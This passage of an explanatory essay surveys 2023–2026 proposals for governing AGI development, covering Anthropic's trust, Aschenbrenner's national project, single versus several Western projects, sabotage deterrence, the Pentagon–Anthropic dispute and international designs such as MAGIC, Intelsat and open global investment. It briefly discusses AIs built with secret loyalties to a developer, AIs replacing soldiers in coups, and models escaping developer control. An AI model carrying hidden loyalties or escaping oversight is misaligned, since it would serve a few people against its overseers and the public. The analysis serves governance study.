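The first trustees in 2023 included Christiano. By October 2026 one of the five places was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All have experience that would help them oversee a large company, but none has made a career in alignment research. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked designed for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees can hire technical advisers, but they would have to judge which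 advice to believe, a difficulty Yudkowsky had described in 2017.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. He had also seen no explicit rule in the filing requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. If executives make that decision, the trust may hear about it too late for replacing directors to help.

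The arrangement also does nothing about competitors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its main plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

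## 2023 to 2026: the case for and against a national government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for putting the US government in charge of AGI. He worked on the OpenAI team led by Sutskever and Leike until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would have an AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He argued that every alternative was worse. Hibbard, Tomasik and Bostrom had all expected a state to step in eventually, and in 2017 Brockman had listed a government project as OpenAI's last stage.

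### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". But he also called a government project the only sane option available, so he was arguing that the government should build AGI as well as predicting that it would. A reader can accept the prediction and still dislike the idea of a government project.

Aschenbrenner based the forecast on a comparison with early 2020. In late February most Americans were ignoring the coronavirus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He expected AI to cause a similar shock around 2026 or 2027, perhaps when a model helped a novice make a biological weapon or when officials found Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. He did not expect the government to respond well. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only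 $6,000 for his research, and the full atomic bomb effort did not begin until December 1941. He thought that if a project was coming anyway, it should start early, because officials would need a couple of years to secure and merge the laboratories.

He doubted that the government would literally nationalise the companies. It might hire them as it hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud computing firms. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would in effect command the project, while company staff did most of the building. He noted that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never own a finished one, so his plan would give companies a larger role than they have had with any other weapon of mass destruction.

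His case for government control relied heavily on the danger of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the system. He thought no private company could protect its weights from Chinese intelligence services that had made stealing them their first priority. Adequate security would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, making them work in sealed rooms and guarding the data centres against attack. If companies failed to secure their models, their safety precautions would hardly matter, because the thief would decide how carefully to run the stolen model.

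This is a good argument for government protection, but a state can guard a laboratory without running it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI planned for a national project in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They gave separate sections to the security of buildings, chips, software, power supplies and staff, and treated the chain of command and ownership as further questions.

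Aschenbrenner had a different reason for wanting the government in command. He thought superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the US government. He didn't trust company boards to prevent this, because the special structures that AI laboratories had designed "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably meaning OpenAI's in November 2023. He thought the government was a safer choice because the constitution, the courts and the habits of a professional army had restrained it for centuries. He pointed out that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

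He also thought that only a merged project with a clear lead over China would have time to be careful. He expected the most dangerous period to last about a year, while AIs rapidly improved other AIs. If tests of the newest system gave ambiguous results, its makers might consider delaying the next training run by three months. But a company couldn't easily wait while its competitors continued, nor could the United States if China had stolen the model. He thought regulation would be far too slow for such decisions, but admitted he was not confident that a government project would make them competently.

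In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach compared the predictions with events. Most of the predictions about technology were on track or had already happened. Much of the political forecast had not come true, though Aschenbrenner's deadline is 2028. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not created the project using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry.

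### A congressional commission asks for a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the top one was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

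The Commission wanted companies to do the work of its proposed Manhattan Project. A commenter in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a forum discussion, pointed to a clause asking Congress for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The original Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, but the Army commanded it and the government owned the plants. The Commission did not say who would own an AGI or decide how to use it.

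The Commission's main motive was rivalry with China. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two commissioners, noted that both parties wanted to outcompete China, while neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead over China partly so that the United States could give some of it up for safety, but the Commission asked for a race without asking for a pause of this kind.

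The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the Commission's evidence "threadbare". Weak evidence matters especially here because a programme to beat China to AGI could persuade China to start racing if it was not already.

### One Western project or several

Two weeks later, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought published a comparison of having one Western AGI project with having several. They expected the US government to work closely with AGI developers in either case, so they mainly asked how many projects there should be.

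A single project would end racing between Western developers, but Hadshar and Davidson thought this benefit might be small, because teams inside a large project can still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reason to look for faults in a rival's system, publish safety research that makes them seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Brundage had raised a similar objection to the race model in 2015.

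The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computers would probably speed up the American effort, and a country with a longer lead can pause for longer without being overtaken. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project down. China might pool its own computers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a large lead.

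In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so these effects could cancel out. For example, if pooling raises the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and Chinese alarm raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

Aschenbrenner was most confident in his argument about security, but Hadshar and Davidson found reasons to doubt that too. One project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It is also a more tempting target, so foreign agencies might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones put together. The government could also provide good security to several separate companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson thought that merging the projects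 was more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

They worried most about power. A single project would control more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI, because no companies would be competing to sell it. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Congress could impose checks and require the project to sell its services widely, but a later government could drop such rules, whereas a company that faces competitors has to keep selling to survive.

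Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralising was probably bad on balance because of this concentration of power. They stressed how unsure they were, and told readers who felt very confident that it would be good that "you shouldn't be". Their conclusion depended heavily on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI was below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field would put it. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for even a modest improvement in safety, if they thought a single project would provide one, which Hadshar and Davidson doubted.

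They also answered people who thought a single project was inevitable and wanted to start designing a good one. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI cost $100 billion to train and earned $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could stop one developer from getting too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A government that wants AGI for national security can sign contracts with several companies, as it does for other weapons.

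Hadshar and Davidson thought that doing either arrangement well rather than badly mattered more than the choice between one project and several. One of their better versions would centralise only safety testing and pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The project would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which the companies would adapt and compete to sell. This would keep a very expensive step under strong security and still leave customers a choice.

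The project would still have the strongest model before anyone else, and might delay sharing it. Developers also now rely much more on later training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. So companies could add dangerous abilities after the central safety tests, unless the project tested their versions too.

### Whether rivals would allow it

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that advocates of an American Manhattan Project had neglected how other countries would respond. China would face permanent domination if the project succeeded, and everyone might die if its makers lost control of the AI. A rival would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished,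 and a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide. The rival could start with espionage, go on to cyberattacks that quietly ruined training runs, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could keep the peace if each power knew that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage. They wanted states to say clearly what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities. They also wanted tight controls on the spread of AI chips and dangerous models.

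The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a government may not know that a rival is close to superintelligence until too late, or may wrongly believe that it is and start a war. A cyberattack might also delay a project by only a few weeks. Even so, a small chance of a strike on American soil is a serious drawback that neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission had properly considered. Aschenbrenner did foresee attacks on data centres, but saw them as another reason for the government to defend the project.

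This objection applies to companies as well. If a private laboratory seemed about to build superintelligence for the United States, China would have much the same reason to sabotage it. The argument counts against any attempt at a monopoly, though a government project makes that intention harder to deny.

### Seizing power from inside a project

Aschenbrenner wanted government control partly to prevent a chief executive from staging a coup, while Hadshar and Davidson opposed a single project partly because it might make a coup easier. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson and Hadshar published with Lukas Finnveden in April 2025, considered heads of state and military officers as possible plotters, as well as the leaders of AI companies.

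Davidson and his co-authors argued mainly that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running. A coup fails if enough of them refuse, but AI could replace them. Their paper described three dangers. A leader could openly build a workforce of AIs loyal only to that leader. A developer could build secret loyalties into AIs that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AIs that are best at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

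This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. He relied partly on generals refusing illegal orders. But he also noted that a chief executive would not need employees for a coup, because AIs would have replaced most of them. By the same reasoning, a president with AI officers would not need generals. Constitutional checks might still work, but someone would have to build them into the AIs, for example by training military systems to refuse unlawful orders.

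*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies that could apply to a company or a government. They include rules that forbid AIs from helping with a coup, independent inspections for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one body. Shared access is easier with several developers. If there were a single project, its leaders would have to agree to give Congress, the courts and outside auditors their own access to its models.

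### How to make a national project safer

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined how the United States could reduce the danger if it centralised AGI development, but took no position on whether it should. After interviewing specialists, she proposed seven features. Technical staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed any dangerous ability on a set list. Staff could also use an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the White House.

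The most important feature is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make the case that each new stage was safe before starting it. Separate teams would estimate the risk of catastrophe and audit the project's work. Others would plan for stolen models or an internal power grab, and develop ways to verify an international agreement. The project would also limit how much of its research AIs could take over. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted its leaders to remain willing to give up the race if they could not align the system in time.

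Such a board would have a firmer legal basis than OpenAI's had in 2023, but it might face a similar problem. A president who believed that China was a month behind could put great pressure on experts who wanted to pause for six months, and most of the project's staff might side with the president. The board's power would depend on whether the president obeyed the law and whether anyone could enforce it in secret proceedings.

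Hastings-Woodhouse also described how the government might create a single project without formally taking over any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts and can control the supply of essential materials. If the project took enough of the country's AI chips, nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

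### The military becomes a customer

Hibbard had feared that a government's AI would pursue military power, and Shulman and Armstrong had feared that an arms race would favour the most careless state. They pictured an army building AGI or seizing it from someone else. By 2026 the US military was instead buying AI from companies, and the dispute was over whether those companies could limit how the military used it.

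The companies had become much more willing to sell to the military. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. Anthropic allowed many national security uses of its model, Claude, but still prohibited its use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

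Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the following sequence of events from a court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the department rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor.

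A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the blacklisting, ruling that it probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported another ruling in the company's favour in August. But the department had also acted under a separate law on the security of government purchases. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk.

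Aschenbrenner's argument about command favours the department, because an elected government is accountable for the army and Amodei is not. The research on coups gives some support to Anthropic, because autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are among the tools that would let a leader do without the cooperation of soldiers and police. A law could forbid those uses, but permitting "any lawful use" gives no protection where no law forbids them or where officials interpret the law loosely.

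The refusal may not have denied the military much. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Google, despite its old pledge to DeepMind's founders, accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Competition between developers let the military turn to other companies, but it also let Anthropic refuse, which nobody outside the government could have done in a single national project.

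### Federal involvement by December 2026

No federal measure in place by December 2026 made the government the builder of AGI. The Genesis Mission came closest in its language, because the executive order Trump signed to create it in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project. But ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes its purpose as using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The Energy Department runs it with help from companies. It may train scientific models on government computers, but it is not an attempt to build AGI.

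The government has mostly asked companies for information and early access. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that a national security memorandum the same month told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to help protect their models and data centres from foreign theft. Hadshar and Davidson thought a government could give several companies this kind of protection without merging them.

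In late September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would largely police themselves. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Three of the four agencies deal with intelligence, defence and competition, but none has a programme to train a leading model.

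The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force commissioned a report on risks from the president's science advisers and planned a system through which companies would report hacks and other failures. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The Force must determine the federal government's responsibility for AI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so it could still recommend something closer to Aschenbrenner's project.

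Congress was considering bills that would make the government a regulator. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require licensed outside evaluators to assess leading developers. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains when the draft would let the government block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

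The draft was in some ways weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for the models. The draft required a court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not what harm releasing it might do. Hashim thought its provisions on company security and on AIs that do AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic admitted that a section overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

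Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic was more afraid of rules enforced against it alone than of a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Seven months before the leak, the Pentagon had ordered Claude removed from its systems.

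## 2023 to 2026: proposals for an international project

From 2023, several writers proposed sharing the project of building AGI between countries. If the US government built AGI alone, people everywhere else would have to trust that government. The proposals range from a single guarded laboratory, with a worldwide ban on rivals, to ordinary companies whose shares foreigners can buy.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

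In an April 2023 *Financial Times* article, Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, described an imaginary "island" where everyone trying to build what he called God-like AI would work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the island's AI elsewhere until its makers had proved it safe. Two months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests leading models.

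That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed a similar idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only organisation allowed to train AI models with more than a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, based on the leading models of the time. They thought inspecting finished models would be too late, because a system might become dangerous during training.

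Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud computing companies to block larger training runs, and would check that the other signatories did the same. Later they would keep a register of AI chips. They would also refuse to sell the chips, or the equipment for making them, to any country that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move slowly to stronger systems, and would stop and wait for new ideas if they could not prove the current systems safe. Staff would work in separate groups and accept monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for leaks and could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They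 expected the first products to be scientific results, such as new medicines, which the consortium could share with every member at almost no extra cost.

Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that their design had weaknesses. As algorithms improve, people can build dangerous systems with less compute, so the consortium would have to keep lowering its limit. A single centre might also make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and an international staff would be harder to keep secure. They therefore suggested that many countries join the ban but that few people do the most sensitive research. Most members would give up building AGI in return for benefits from a laboratory whose work they could not see. The proposal has no voting rule that would let those members overrule the laboratory's managers.

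Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether the plan was politically possible. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans and later turn them into a treaty. A ban that strict would end the race even without the consortium. The consortium would allow AGI development to continue under the ban.

*Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies to prevent human extinction, combined the consortium with a worldwide cap on compute. The consortium would be the only legal builder of AGI and would help to prevent anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally. Yudkowsky had expected the operators of the first safe AGI to have the power to stop others in any case.

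### The comparison with CERN

Hogarth cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof that governments can take over potentially dangerous research and remove the profit motive. Many others have called for a "CERN for AI" but meant different things by it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), such a body could supply computing to any large AI research project, or work only on understanding and controlling AI. The comparison with CERN is based mainly on the cost of the equipment, which even some countries cannot afford.

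In most other ways CERN is a poor model for an AGI project. European governments founded it in 1954 for basic research, and its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AGI laboratory would build something that armies and companies badly want, and it could not safely publish everything it learned. CERN has also never had to stop others from doing the same research. American laboratories ran competing accelerators for decades, and CERN's largest machine is unique only because nobody else has paid to build one like it.

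Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed two different projects modelled on CERN. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that governments should begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. He hoped this would lead to an international CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day to a body that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. By February 2025 he was calling for a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would work together on the last steps towards AGI. He also wanted inspectors to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body like the United Nations to decide how to use the technology. This plan is close to the secluded research centre he had imagined in DeepMind's early years. He has meanwhile continued to build AGI for Google, so his statements are evidence of what he would prefer but not of what he expects.

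Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated the jobs that people wanted an international body to do and sketched four institutions to do them:

- A commission would bring experts together to agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is.
- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or buy advanced AI and share it among its members.
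- An "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN, would give leading researchers a large amount of compute for work on safety.

Only the Collaborative might build leading models, and even it could contract the work out to existing companies. Ho and colleagues suggested offering access to its technology as a reward for countries that accepted safety rules or limits on military AI. A neutral group of countries with strong AI of its own might also make an arms race less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less. But Ho and colleagues were unsure whether the Collaborative could share powerful technology widely, as it would have to, without also spreading its dangerous uses.

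The Safety Project would avoid much of that problem, but it would depend on companies for access to their models. Companies might refuse for fear that visiting researchers would copy the models. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the labs building the most dangerous systems, although joint appointments could reduce that loss. Ho and colleagues did not claim that any of the four was the best.

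### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published the most detailed design for an international AGI project in January 2026, as part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series*. The series argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are misleading models because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than science or war. It presents Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites, as a better model.

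Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements, and its members expected to make money from it. Bostrom describes how its voting rules limited the power that members got from investing. One of its two governing bodies gave every country one vote, and some decisions needed more than a simple majority. The United States dominated at first, but other countries gained influence over time. MacAskill wanted to copy this compromise by letting the United States run an AGI project from day to day while giving other countries real influence over a few important decisions.

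**Members.** The project would have nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could join later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion, though companies would have no vote. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join. China would be welcome as an ordinary member, but he assumed that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. He called the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thought such a group might be the only way to stop one country from making every decision.

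The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would own the resulting models. To get well ahead of everyone else, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepted that this would bring AGI sooner, but in return he wanted the project to be able to stop and start at critical moments, especially once AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves.

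Members of the project would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. Inspectors would check that any approved outside model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Another note in the series suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all automating AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author was unsure whether developers could separate the two kinds.

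A country that stayed outside but obeyed the limit would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

Votes would follow ownership, which Forethought divides as follows.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
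| Reserved for all countries that obey the limit | 10% |
| Sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what goals it can give the AI, deploying a model and amending the treaty.

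Suppose the United States wants to deploy a model and every share carries a vote. It has 52% of the votes and needs 66.7%. If all eight of the other founders agree, the total is 67%, which is just enough. If a founder with 1% refuses, the total falls to 66% and the United States needs another supporter. It could also try to bypass its allies by winning over the later buyers, whose 23% would bring its total to 75%. The requirement for founders' consent would prevent this, because any four of the nine founders could block the decision.

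However, MacAskill's draft treaty leaves this requirement out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. It also doesn't specify how to count shares that nobody has bought yet, or shares held by companies, which can't vote. If unsold shares don't count, at most 77% of the total could vote at first, so the American 52% would be at least 67.5% of the votes. That would be enough for the United States to make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. MacAskill warned that his specifics were almost certainly wrong, and adding a sentence or two would fix this one. But the omission affects the plan's main legal protection against American control.

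MacAskill also proposed physical protections. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would be able to shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill doubted that the United States would let other countries shut the data centres down. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those. Encryption would give less protection once a model was in use, because somebody has to decrypt the weights to run it.

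The United States might join an international project to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If it hesitated, other countries could threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, sell them to China, or build a rival project, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus. MacAskill advised the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating. He thought such threats would be more plausible if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion soon, but he thought they would more likely see AI as roughly as important as electricity or the internet. If they changed their minds only when AGI was very close, there might be little time to negotiate a treaty.

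The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought thinks the time limit matters because the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, and nine countries have no right to decide permanently how the world is governed.

MacAskill only tentatively favoured an international project over the alternatives. He worried that it would be slow and bureaucratic, that its form of government would be very unusual, and that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He had become more hesitant since the first draft, and now thought it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought published the note as work in progress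 and did not plan to continue most of the research.

### Companies build AGI and the world buys shares

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended collaboration between projects, but by 2025 he preferred that companies build AGI. Under his proposal, "open global investment", people and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The country where a company is based would regulate it and promise not to nationalise it. Bostrom thought existing companies already came fairly close to this, so his proposal is partly an argument against replacing them.

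In his example of an American company, investors from a rival power such as China could own shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20% per country. The company could put data centres abroad to make it harder for the US government to seize everything. Several foreign governments could also hold digital keys that they could use together to shut down the data centres if the United States broke its promises.

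The model does not forbid anyone from building AGI. Bostrom left open whether there should be one company or several. If having only one was safer, the United States could license a single company and press other countries to ban its competitors.

His main argument was that his plan could start sooner than a treaty, which might take years. Company law already exists, private investors can provide the money, and AI companies would resist his plan less than a takeover. He noted that a 2024 United Nations report had proposed only modest first steps, including a scientific panel and help for countries with less expertise. If AGI is close, an arrangement that governments can improve gradually may do more good than a better one that arrives too late.

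He also made a separate case against each of the rival models:

- **Manhattan Project.** A government project needs only the government's approval, whereas his model would usually require a company and a government to agree. Foreign investors would also share in the profits, so their countries would have a little less reason to race or sabotage the project.
- **CERN.** Besides finding it hard to keep secrets, a joint laboratory might be too slow to compete with companies. Setting it up would not make existing companies or national projects disappear.
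- **Intelsat.** A consortium of governments would need a great deal of public money. It would also lack private owners with political influence, who might help to prevent the United States from seizing it. Bostrom compared this to the way multinational companies take on prominent local families as partners in countries with unreliable courts.

Bostrom conceded that other countries might see a partnership between governments as more legitimate than an American company, and might also prefer it because the United States would not tax their share of the profits. China might agree to close its own AGI projects for a joint one, but not for an American corporation. He thought that either kind of agreement was remote in 2025.

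Two problems make the model less likely to spread control. First, shares could carry different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares have one vote each and others have 1,000. If the public owned 99% of the shares, with one vote each, and the founders owned the other 1%, with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom wanted both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders have good reason to keep the votes. Second, he thought AI might improve too quickly for new regulations to keep up. The result would then depend heavily on the judgement of whoever was in charge, and small shareholders would have little chance to intervene.

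When Bostrom shared the paper online, some readers objected to who would benefit. One had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, when it was worth $1 billion, because of the danger from AI. This reader thought the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had worked and invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He added that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates did not approach 100%. Another reader thought the unfairness was acceptable, given how bleak many of the alternatives looked.

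A more technical objection concerned Bostrom's claim that governments could add whatever regulation they liked. If regulation made companies give up profitable but harmful work, the companies might stop supporting the plan, and governments might have to provide more of the money. The model would then lose some of the advantages Bostrom had recommended it for. He replied that public spending would be optional, and that companies would still prefer regulation and government investment to being shut down or taken over. His reply is plausible for mild rules, but less so for a rule that stops a company from training its next model.

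Other readers rejected the whole comparison. One wrote that the only safe AGI was no AGI, and that most people had never consented to the risk. Bostrom was comparing ways to build AGI, so his argument for companies does not rebut the view that nobody should build it yet.

### How the designs compare

Bostrom's model would be by far the quickest to start, because the companies already exist. MacAskill's plan needs a treaty among nine governments, and the consortium needs a ban that nearly every capable country will enforce. The consortium would deliberately develop AI slowly, while MacAskill's project would speed it up to gain a lead. For an emergency, Forethought considered a lighter arrangement in which the United States would pause leading AI development for a month once systems crossed agreed thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to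 settle questions that diplomats have not already discussed, and it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the treaties.

Verification is hardest for the consortium and for MacAskill's project, which both depend on limiting what outsiders train. Inspectors can look for the large numbers of chips that big training runs need, but it is difficult to choose the right limit. MacAskill's limit is 1,000 times higher than the one proposed in 2023, because training runs had grown so much. But better algorithms make smaller runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the limit. Ho and colleagues added that states might fear that others would cheat secretly or that inspectors would learn their secrets. Bostrom's basic model avoids these problems only because it sets no limit on outsiders.

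None of the designs has a convincing way to bring China in. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that the United States and China would champion the consortium together. MacAskill would let China buy some of the last 23% of the shares, but the United States would always have more than twice as many. He acknowledged that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. Bostrom would let Chinese investors buy into American companies, but he expected China to continue its own AGI work in case the United States refused to sell it the technology. American officials can also block such investments on security grounds. China has more to gain from a joint project if it believes that racing could kill everyone, but then it might also support a simple ban.

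Whether these plans concentrate power depends on what would happen without them. If the alternative is a project run by the US government alone, MacAskill's plan gives eight other countries some ability to resist a dictatorship. But it puts far more power in one place than several competing companies would, which was Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single Western project. The consortium would concentrate power the most, because no other organisation could legally build a comparable system. Bostrom's model would concentrate it the least if several companies kept pace with one another. If one company pulled far ahead, its executives and the government that regulated them would be in control, however many foreigners owned its shares.

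### What governments were discussing in late 2026

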